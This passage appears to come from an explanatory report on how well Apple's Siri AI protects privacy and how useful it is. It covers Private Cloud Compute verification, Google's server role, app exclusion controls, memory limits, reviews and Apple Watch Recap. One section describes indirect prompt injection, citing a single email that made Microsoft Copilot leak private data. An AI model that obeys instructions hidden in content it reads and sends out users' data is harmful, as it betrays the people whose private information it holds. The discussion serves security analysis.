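Dittmar and colleagues also found that the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code, so anyone who had read only the source would have believed that the servers performed it. Researchers cannot rebuild the running software from Apple's source to confirm that the two match. They have to study the compiled programs instead, which lack the labels that would help explain what each part does. When Dittmar and colleagues reported the flaws, Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change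 the protocol or the checks.

Another weakness is that Apple's servers could run new software for almost three months before outsiders can study it. Phones trust a version as soon as Apple adds it to the log, but Apple promises only to publish it within 90 days, or sooner if it releases a relevant update. If Apple listed a version that copied people's requests, the log would preserve evidence of it, and researchers could demand to see the software. This is a strong deterrent for a company that advertises its privacy, but it wouldn't recover the copied requests.

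Even with immediate publication, knowing which program is running would not establish what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with an experiment modelled on Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses Private Cloud Compute to prove that a photo is genuine. They built two server programs and listed both in a log as approved. The first processed photos without keeping any data, while the second secretly kept data about each photo. Across 27 photos, both programs passed every check and returned identical images. The researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of a photo almost perfectly from the data the second program kept.

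Husain and Nguyen used their own simulation rather than Apple's servers, and they don't accuse Apple of keeping photos. Their experiment also left out Apple's best defence, that a researcher could take the second program apart and find the extra code. But it shows that a phone's automatic check cannot replace a researcher's inspection.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a similar system, the servers Meta built to run AI features on encrypted WhatsApp messages. The firm found several serious flaws that undermined the system's privacy, and Meta fixed them all before launch. Apple doesn't mention a comparable public audit in either of its main accounts of Private Cloud Compute.

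Reviewers can also see a weakness without realising how an attacker could use it. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) describes a break-in that month at a smaller AI provider, where the hardware worked but the software inside it had a flaw. Volunteer reviewers had noticed an unprotected entry point in August but missed the steps the attacker later took.

NCC Group, another security firm, reviewed Google's private AI servers, which are separate from Apple's. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the firm found Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. The same seems largely true of Apple, which writes the server software, approves each version for the log and writes the iPhone software that checks it. An Apple engineer acting alone should not be able to read the woman's question. But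 Apple as a company could redesign the system to make that possible, and users would then depend on outsiders to notice the change.

### Google's part

Siri's most powerful model also involves Google. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported that the model came from a specialised version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Google reportedly licenses it to Apple for about $1 billion a year. Apple's technical account gives neither figure.

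Shortly before the June conference, The Information reported that some of the processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple confirmed this in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the first use of the system outside Apple's own buildings. Google's machines handle the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the AI uses other software. These tasks, such as planning a trip from someone's emails and calendar, probably also involve the most personal material.

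Some Siri requests therefore do reach computers that Google runs. Apple's claim is that Google cannot read them there.

The claim depends on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Schneier on Security explains that such hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. So in principle, Apple can rent computers from Google without trusting Google with the data. The separation is incomplete because Intel and Nvidia supply the main processors, but Google supplies a security chip called Titan.

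Apple requires two independent vendors to vouch for any component that an attacker could use to leak people's data. If this works, a false report from a Google chip would not be enough on its own to get past an iPhone's checks. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Husain and Nguyen point out that users must still trust more companies, more low-level software and more supply chains than when Apple ran everything on its own chips.

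The companies describe Google's access in slightly different terms. Apple says that all its original protections apply in Google's data centres, including the rule that nobody has special access to a running server. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, make the same commitment for Google and say the data stays encrypted and isolated, but do not explicitly say that Google cannot read it. NVIDIA is the most direct, saying that "not even the system's builders" can look at people's conversations. In its September privacy notice, Apple promises that it cannot access the data but doesn't mention Google.

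None of them lists what Google can see. As the host, Google can presumably tell how busy the machines are and how much encrypted traffic they receive. That would reveal little about any one person if, as Apple says, the traffic carries nothing that identifies them.

Outsiders have had less chance to check the Google servers than Apple's. In June, Apple said it would phase in its full protections on the Google servers over the summer, during Siri AI testing, but it didn't say which would come last. Google says the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that others could inspect it. Apple also promised to publish all the server programs and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, which would let them test the real hardware.

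Apple planned to publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme "later this year", but neither these nor any independent examination of the Google servers seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Dittmar and colleagues finished their experiments in March, before Apple announced the arrangement. In June, Scientific American judged that the arrangement's security rested largely on Apple's word, so that still looks fair for the part of the system that handles the hardest requests.

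### Why deleting data does not limit access

Siri could expose private information even if Private Cloud Compute worked perfectly, because deletion limits what happens to information after Siri has used it, but not what Siri can read or where the information goes next.

In a demonstration at the June conference, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri searched the user's messages, found a mention of coconut cookies and prepared an invitation to a group chat that included the menu. If Siri had instead included a remark about someone's illness, and the user had sent the invitation without reading it closely, the whole group would have had a copy even if the server had deleted its own.

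The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes a similar point in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026). It accepts that the new Siri is far more powerful and arguably more useful, but says this comes "at the cost of deeper access". Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, so someone who swipes down to find an app or a phone number is now using Siri too, perhaps without meaning to.

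Access also exposes Siri to the kind of hijacking that Apple warned about in its dispute with the EU, and encryption cannot prevent it. An assistant receives its user's instructions in the same stream as the text of emails, web pages and documents, and may mistake part of that text for an instruction. Researchers call an attack that exploits this an indirect prompt injection. Siri AI can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. Simon Willison, the software engineer who criticised the OpenAI court order, warns that this combination leaves an assistant especially exposed.

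In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, leak private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Scientific American reported no such attack on Siri AI, but as of June no independent researcher had tested it in everyday use.

Keeping nothing on Apple's servers would not prevent this kind of attack, because the assistant itself would send the data away. Giving the assistant less to read does help.

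### Apple's controls for excluding apps

When Siri AI launched, users could limit its access to an app only through several separate switches. Apple says one of them, Learn from this App, stops an app from contributing information that personalises Siri. Another removes the app's content from search. But neither users nor developers could block on-screen awareness, which lets Siri answer questions about whatever is on the display.

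Apple simplified this six weeks later. In iOS 27.2, released in October, users can add apps to an Excluded Apps list in the Siri settings, which stops Siri AI from reading their contents or seeing them on the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, notes that EFF had campaigned for such a setting, even if it meant losing some features. Someone who excludes Messages, for example, can no longer ask Siri to read or answer a text.

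EFF is mainly concerned with encrypted messaging apps such as Signal. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that end-to-end encryption cannot guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. If Siri needs a server to summarise the message, the text leaves the phone again. EFF thinks AI built into a device should read encrypted conversations only if the user has opted in. With Apple's list, users have to opt out.

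The setting has other gaps. It works app by app, so excluding a banking app presumably leaves Siri free to read the bank's emails. It also covers only one person's phone. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), a summary of Apple's and EFF's guidance, infers that another member of a group chat could still use Siri on the same messages. The same update gave Siri more to read, including voicemails, photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, and Safari's browsing history.

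Users also can't restrict Siri to the models on the phone, an option that EFF wants and that Samsung has offered for its own AI features. The device determines whether a request needs a server without notifying the user. Dittmar and colleagues warn that anyone who turns on Apple's AI features has all their emails sent to Private Cloud Compute for summaries. Their table contradicts this, since it lists automatic email previews as running on the device and only the fuller summaries as needing a server. The mistake is understandable, because nothing on the screen shows whether a summary was made on the device or on a server.

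People who want none of these features may also find them hard to avoid, although they can return to the old Siri. Dormann (2026), a security researcher, complained the day after the release that iOS 27 had no single switch for turning off Apple Intelligence, and that upgrading turned its features back on for people who had disabled them. He found a way to block the writing tools, but only through parental-style restrictions in the Screen Time settings.

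App developers can also protect their users. In November, Signal began blocking Apple's and Google's assistants from reading its chats (Cluley, 2026, *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*). The block is on by default on iPhones and Android phones (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). This deals with much of the group chat problem, because other members who have updated the app and leave the block on are protected without having to find a setting. It particularly helps Android users, because Google lets them turn off Gemini's screen access only for all apps at once, not for individual apps.

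## How useful Siri AI is, and what limited memory costs

Each time a user or developer blocks Siri AI's access to an app, the assistant becomes safer but less useful, because most of its information about people comes from their apps. Much less seems to come from its own past conversations.

Gurman predicted limits on that kind of memory, but Apple hasn't announced them. Its October privacy notice says only that Siri may use the history of requests on the device to personalise answers.

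Gurman may still have been right that Siri would remember less than its rivals. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all use facts from earlier chats in later ones. Viticci, in his MacStories review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, lists memory among the features that OpenAI, Anthropic and others now offer, and finds that Siri AI has very little in common with their products. Apple probably built a more limited memory from the start, rather than matching its rivals' memory and then making it expire.

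Siri can also store facts outside the chat. When one tester asked it to remember that someone was their boss, it added this to that person's contact card. This is a good approach because the user can see and correct the fact there. But deleting the conversation presumably doesn't change the contact card, so some facts given to Siri may last for years even if the user chooses the 30-day setting.

### Looking things up instead of remembering them

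Siri makes up for some of its missing memory by searching. Apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages share their contents with the iPhone's Spotlight search index, as MacRumors explains. When someone asks a question, Apple's software uses the index to find relevant items and a separate "toolbox" to find app functions that might help. The index matches meaning as well as exact words, so a user who asks for the door code Sarah texted should get it even if Sarah only wrote "it's 4471 to get in".

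*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) lists the requests Pogue made over about 24 hours in late September, soon after the public release. Siri found his loyalty number while he was at a hotel desk with people queuing behind him. When he couldn't remember the name of a barbecue restaurant from his last trip to Austin, Siri worked it out from his photos. Siri also found an email showing that the man due to interview him on stage had been a political producer at CNN from 2005 to 2014.

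None of these answers needed an earlier conversation with Siri. Pogue could have set Keep Conversations to 30 days, or deleted every chat as soon as it ended, and Siri would still have found the restaurant. The email answer was also easier to check than one based on an assistant's memory, because Siri gave the date of the message. An assistant that has only the note "interviewer worked at CNN" may not be able to tell its user where the note came from.

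But Pogue told Siri what to look for each time. Memory is most useful when the user doesn't think to ask. The woman with the peanut allergy wants a safe biscuit recipe without having to tell Siri to check for allergies first. Siri could in principle search her messages for allergies before suggesting a recipe, but none of the requests in Pogue's log required it to run a search the user hadn't asked for.

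Searching also works only if somebody wrote the fact down. Companies email people their flight numbers and hotel bookings, but people are less likely to have a message saying that they hate aisle seats or find long answers tiresome. People tell a chatbot such preferences once and expect it to follow them.

The same access makes some people uneasy. *Siri AI may be privacy-first*, a Tom's Guide article, says in its headline that the personal features "really creep me out". Apple can limit what it stores about these people, but the assistant is useful to them only if they let it read their messages.

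### What deleting chats costs

The claim that deleting history makes an assistant worse covers three possible losses, and Keep Conversations causes them to very different degrees.

The first drawback, which is certain, is that the user can't go back to a deleted conversation. Someone who spends three months comparing used cars with Siri, with the 30-day setting on, will have lost the early comparisons by the time she is ready to buy. She could copy the useful parts into Notes, where Siri can find them later, but she has to decide what matters before the chat is deleted.

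Deleting old chats matters little for short requests. In June, Apple (2026) said the Apple Watch could suggest continuing a "recent conversation", and a 30-day limit would rarely interfere with that. Pogue put the history to a more unusual use and turned the Siri app's log into an article. He published it within a week, so even the shortest setting would have kept the log long enough.

The second possible loss is that Siri stops using personal facts. That depends on whether the history Siri uses for personalisation is separate from the one in the app, which Apple hasn't explained. A user could test this by mentioning her peanut allergy in one conversation, then asking for a biscuit recipe in a new one. If the recipe included peanuts, Siri would have had no memory of the allergy to lose. If it left them out, she could delete the first conversation and ask again. If the new recipe included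 peanuts, deleting the chat would also have deleted the memory.

Some of that forgetting would help. A woman who told an assistant in January that she was training for a marathon may have injured her knee in April and not want running plans in June. An assistant with a long memory has to work out which facts are out of date, or the user has to correct it. A 30-day limit is a crude solution because it also deletes facts that are still true, such as an allergy.

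The third possible loss is training data, but Keep Conversations has almost no effect on it, because the setting deletes only the encrypted history, which Apple can't read. Apple's rules about collecting data could make Siri worse for everyone, but switching from "Forever" to 30 days doesn't make it any worse.

So limited memory mostly hurts people who use Siri for long projects, and few people have much reason to do that yet.

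### How the released version performs

The most enthusiastic review, and the one with the most examples, is Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026). Jason Snell reports that Pogue tried 125 requests on the final version after using the beta all summer. Pogue called Siri AI "a life changer" and said it replaced most Google searches and most of what people ask ChatGPT or Claude. Snell agreed that it works and called it "quite good" though not perfect. He gives no overall score, but says the failures show that Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

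Pogue's day in Austin included two clear failures. Siri couldn't find a photo of him with Tim Cook, though it found his photos from Apple's headquarters when he asked for those instead. When he asked for the closest food of any kind, Siri sent him to a vending machine 450 feet away, but it was inside a locked government building, so he had to run another block to his hotel.

Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the new assistant "really capable" but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which he thinks the old Siri did at least a little faster. He and Snell also have trouble remembering that Siri can now do things. After years of disappointment, both had stopped asking, a habit that a privacy campaign won't do much to change.

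Viticci is harder on the models, which he finds "subpar compared to the competition". He can't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. But he also calls the product "a breath of fresh air" because it is already on the phone, has information about the user and can act in the apps they use every day. An earlier MacStories article, from the summer test period, said Apple's models felt like "models from two years ago". In May, Reece also had the impression that Apple was about two years behind, though neither measured the gap.

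Pogue and Viticci disagree less than it seems, because they want different things from an assistant. Pogue's log is full of short questions asked while packing, queuing or waiting for a flight. Viticci now works mainly with agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Both can be right about their own use, but Pogue goes too far when he says Siri replaces *most* ChatGPT or Claude interactions. His log includes nothing like drafting a report or fixing a program, which many people use chatbots for.

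Direct comparisons with rivals are few and informal. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* gave Siri five jobs that its writer normally gives to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the writer "wasn't expecting it to be this good". Tom's Guide's *I used Siri AI to plan my entire weekend* also found that Siri did more than its writer expected. Both verdicts are favourable, but they are relative to very low expectations.

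PhoneArena still preferred Gemini. During the test period, a reader commenting on MacRumors' guide to Siri AI said he had given Siri and Gemini the same prompts and found them equally good, except that Gemini generated better images. But he also thought Gemini couldn't search Gmail. It can if the user leaves Google's activity setting on, so he may have tested Gemini without its best source of personal information.

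Siri also can't operate apps the way some rivals can. According to *The New Siri AI*, a review of the test version, it can see what is on the screen but can't press buttons. If neither the app's developer nor Apple has provided an action for a task, Siri declines and often explains how to do it by hand. On a Mac, Claude and OpenAI's Codex can move the mouse and type commands to complete a task. RedShark News reported that Federighi called such abilities "experimental" in June but didn't rule out adding them.

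### Siri Recap on the Apple Watch

The best evidence that privacy protections make an Apple product less useful comes from Siri Recap, which listens to conversations through the Apple Watch Series 12 or Ultra 4 and writes short summaries that the wearer can read in the Siri app. It first appeared on 3 November in a test version of the watch's software, alongside Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). Both features are optional, work only in English and are unavailable in the EU and China and to anyone under 18.

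MacRumors tested Recap for two weeks and called it "Private, But Not Very Useful" in *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), concluding that the privacy safeguards limited what it could do for its wearer. After a day, AppleInsider similarly found in *Hands on* (2026) that the features felt "more like checked boxes" than finished and useful ones.

In its guide to these features, Apple explains how Recap works:

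1. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a sealed part of the iPhone's processor, which even the operating system can't read.
2. That part of the phone turns the speech into text and cuts the text to less than half its length. It removes filler, repetition and anything suggesting the tone of the conversation, but is meant to keep the topics.
3. The phone sends the shortened text to Private Cloud Compute, where one of Apple's models writes the summary.
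4. The summary returns to the phone and watch. Neither Apple nor the wearer has a recording or a transcript.

Apple adds further limits to protect other people in the room. Recap doesn't label speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", though a name spoken aloud may appear in the summary. It is also designed to leave out some sensitive details, such as financial data, government ID numbers and passwords.

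These rules have obvious drawbacks. If two parents agree that one of them will collect the children on Thursday, the summary may include the plan but not which parent agreed to do it. A filter for financial data could remove a mortgage adviser's figures, which might be the one part of a meeting that the wearer wanted to keep. The wearer also has no transcript to check the summary against, and Apple suggests asking the people who were there instead.

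*Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (Bergmann, 2026), a report for the German site Apfelpage, describes a stricter test by Bloomberg's Natalie Lung. She used Recap for a week and compared it with Bee, an Amazon wristband that costs about $50 and keeps much more detailed notes. Recap reduced Apple's quarterly earnings call to 16 bullet points. They left out the folding iPhone Duo, as well as the supply shortages and memory chip prices that the speakers had raised repeatedly. The review concluded that the features add little practical value, according to *Apple Watch's Siri Recap and Live Rewind AI features* (MacDailyNews, 2026).

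Apple's privacy rules explain why the notes were short, but they don't fully explain why a major topic, the new folding phone, was missing. Sixteen bullet points had plenty of room for it, and Apple says the shortening step preserves the topics discussed. Either that step dropped the topic or the model that wrote the summary failed to select it. Better models could fix both problems without storing more data.

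The call also shows a weakness in applying the same rules to every conversation. Apple's executives were speaking to the public, so hiding their identities and discarding their words protected nobody. The rules make far more sense for a conversation with a friend about her divorce.

IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) finds that Recap can misread private conversations, and presents this as a trade-off between more helpful notes and tighter safeguards. One safeguard may contribute directly to these errors. If the phone removes signs of tone before the text reaches the server, a summary might treat a sarcastic remark about being thrilled to work over Christmas as sincere.

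The shortening step may not be worth this drawback. If Private Cloud Compute works as Apple says, Apple could send the full transcript there without exposing it to anyone. Apple may want a second layer of protection in case Private Cloud Compute fails, which would be sensible because the servers are hard to inspect. It may also want to save computing time, since it limits how much each person can use Recap in a day.

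Recap doesn't fully protect bystanders either. Cox (2026) tested the watch for *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, and it captured conversations that the wearer had no part in. Apple says Recap tries to favour the wearer's own conversations by considering how long people speak and how clearly the watch hears them. That would work poorly on a train, where the loudest conversation may be between strangers in the next seats. The watch could probably leave strangers out more reliably if it recognised its wearer's voice, but Apple has chosen not to identify speakers, in order to protect privacy.

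Recap is also the closest match to what Gurman predicted in May. Apple restricts what the summaries contain, and they can auto-delete after up to seven days unless the wearer saves them. Gurman may have heard about plans for Recap and described them as limits on Siri's memory in general, though what he published doesn't mention a watch.

### What explains each weakness

Most of the faults reviewers found in Siri AI would be hard to excuse on privacy grounds, although sceptics suspected that Apple would use privacy to justify an assistant that did less.

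| Weakness | Likeliest explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answers to harder questions | Model quality | Many such questions involve no personal data |
| Can't press buttons in apps | Unfinished software, perhaps caution | Apple calls the ability experimental; it would also give a hijacked assistant more power |
| Few connections to some apps, such as Health | Unfinished software | Siri already reads messages and email, which can be just as private |
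| Slow to pause audio | Unfinished software | The task needs no personal data |
| Missed the photo with Tim Cook | Unclear | Pogue hadn't labelled Cook in his photo library, and recognising unlabelled faces would raise privacy problems |
| Sent Pogue to a locked building | Model quality or poor map data | The location of a vending machine isn't private |
| Recap's notes lack detail | Privacy limits | Apple shortens the text and keeps no transcript |
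| Recap misses major topics | Model quality | Apple says it preserves the topics |
| Recap picks up strangers | Unfinished software, perhaps privacy limits | Recap can't use voices to identify its wearer |

Apple's own explanation for the two-year delay also points to quality. Federighi told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the new Siri, which Apple had already advertised, "didn't converge in a way, quality-wise, that we needed it to", according to Gizmodo. He could have cited privacy as the reason for the delay, but he blamed the software.

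Apple's focus on privacy could still have caused some of the problems in the table that look like poor model quality, since it left Apple with less data from real conversations to learn from. But it wouldn't explain a slow pause button, or why Siri can't yet connect to Apple's own Health app.

Recap's lack of detail is the one weakness Apple could clearly reduce by relaxing a privacy rule. Apple could let the wearer request fuller notes for a particular lecture or public talk, while keeping the present limits for everything else.
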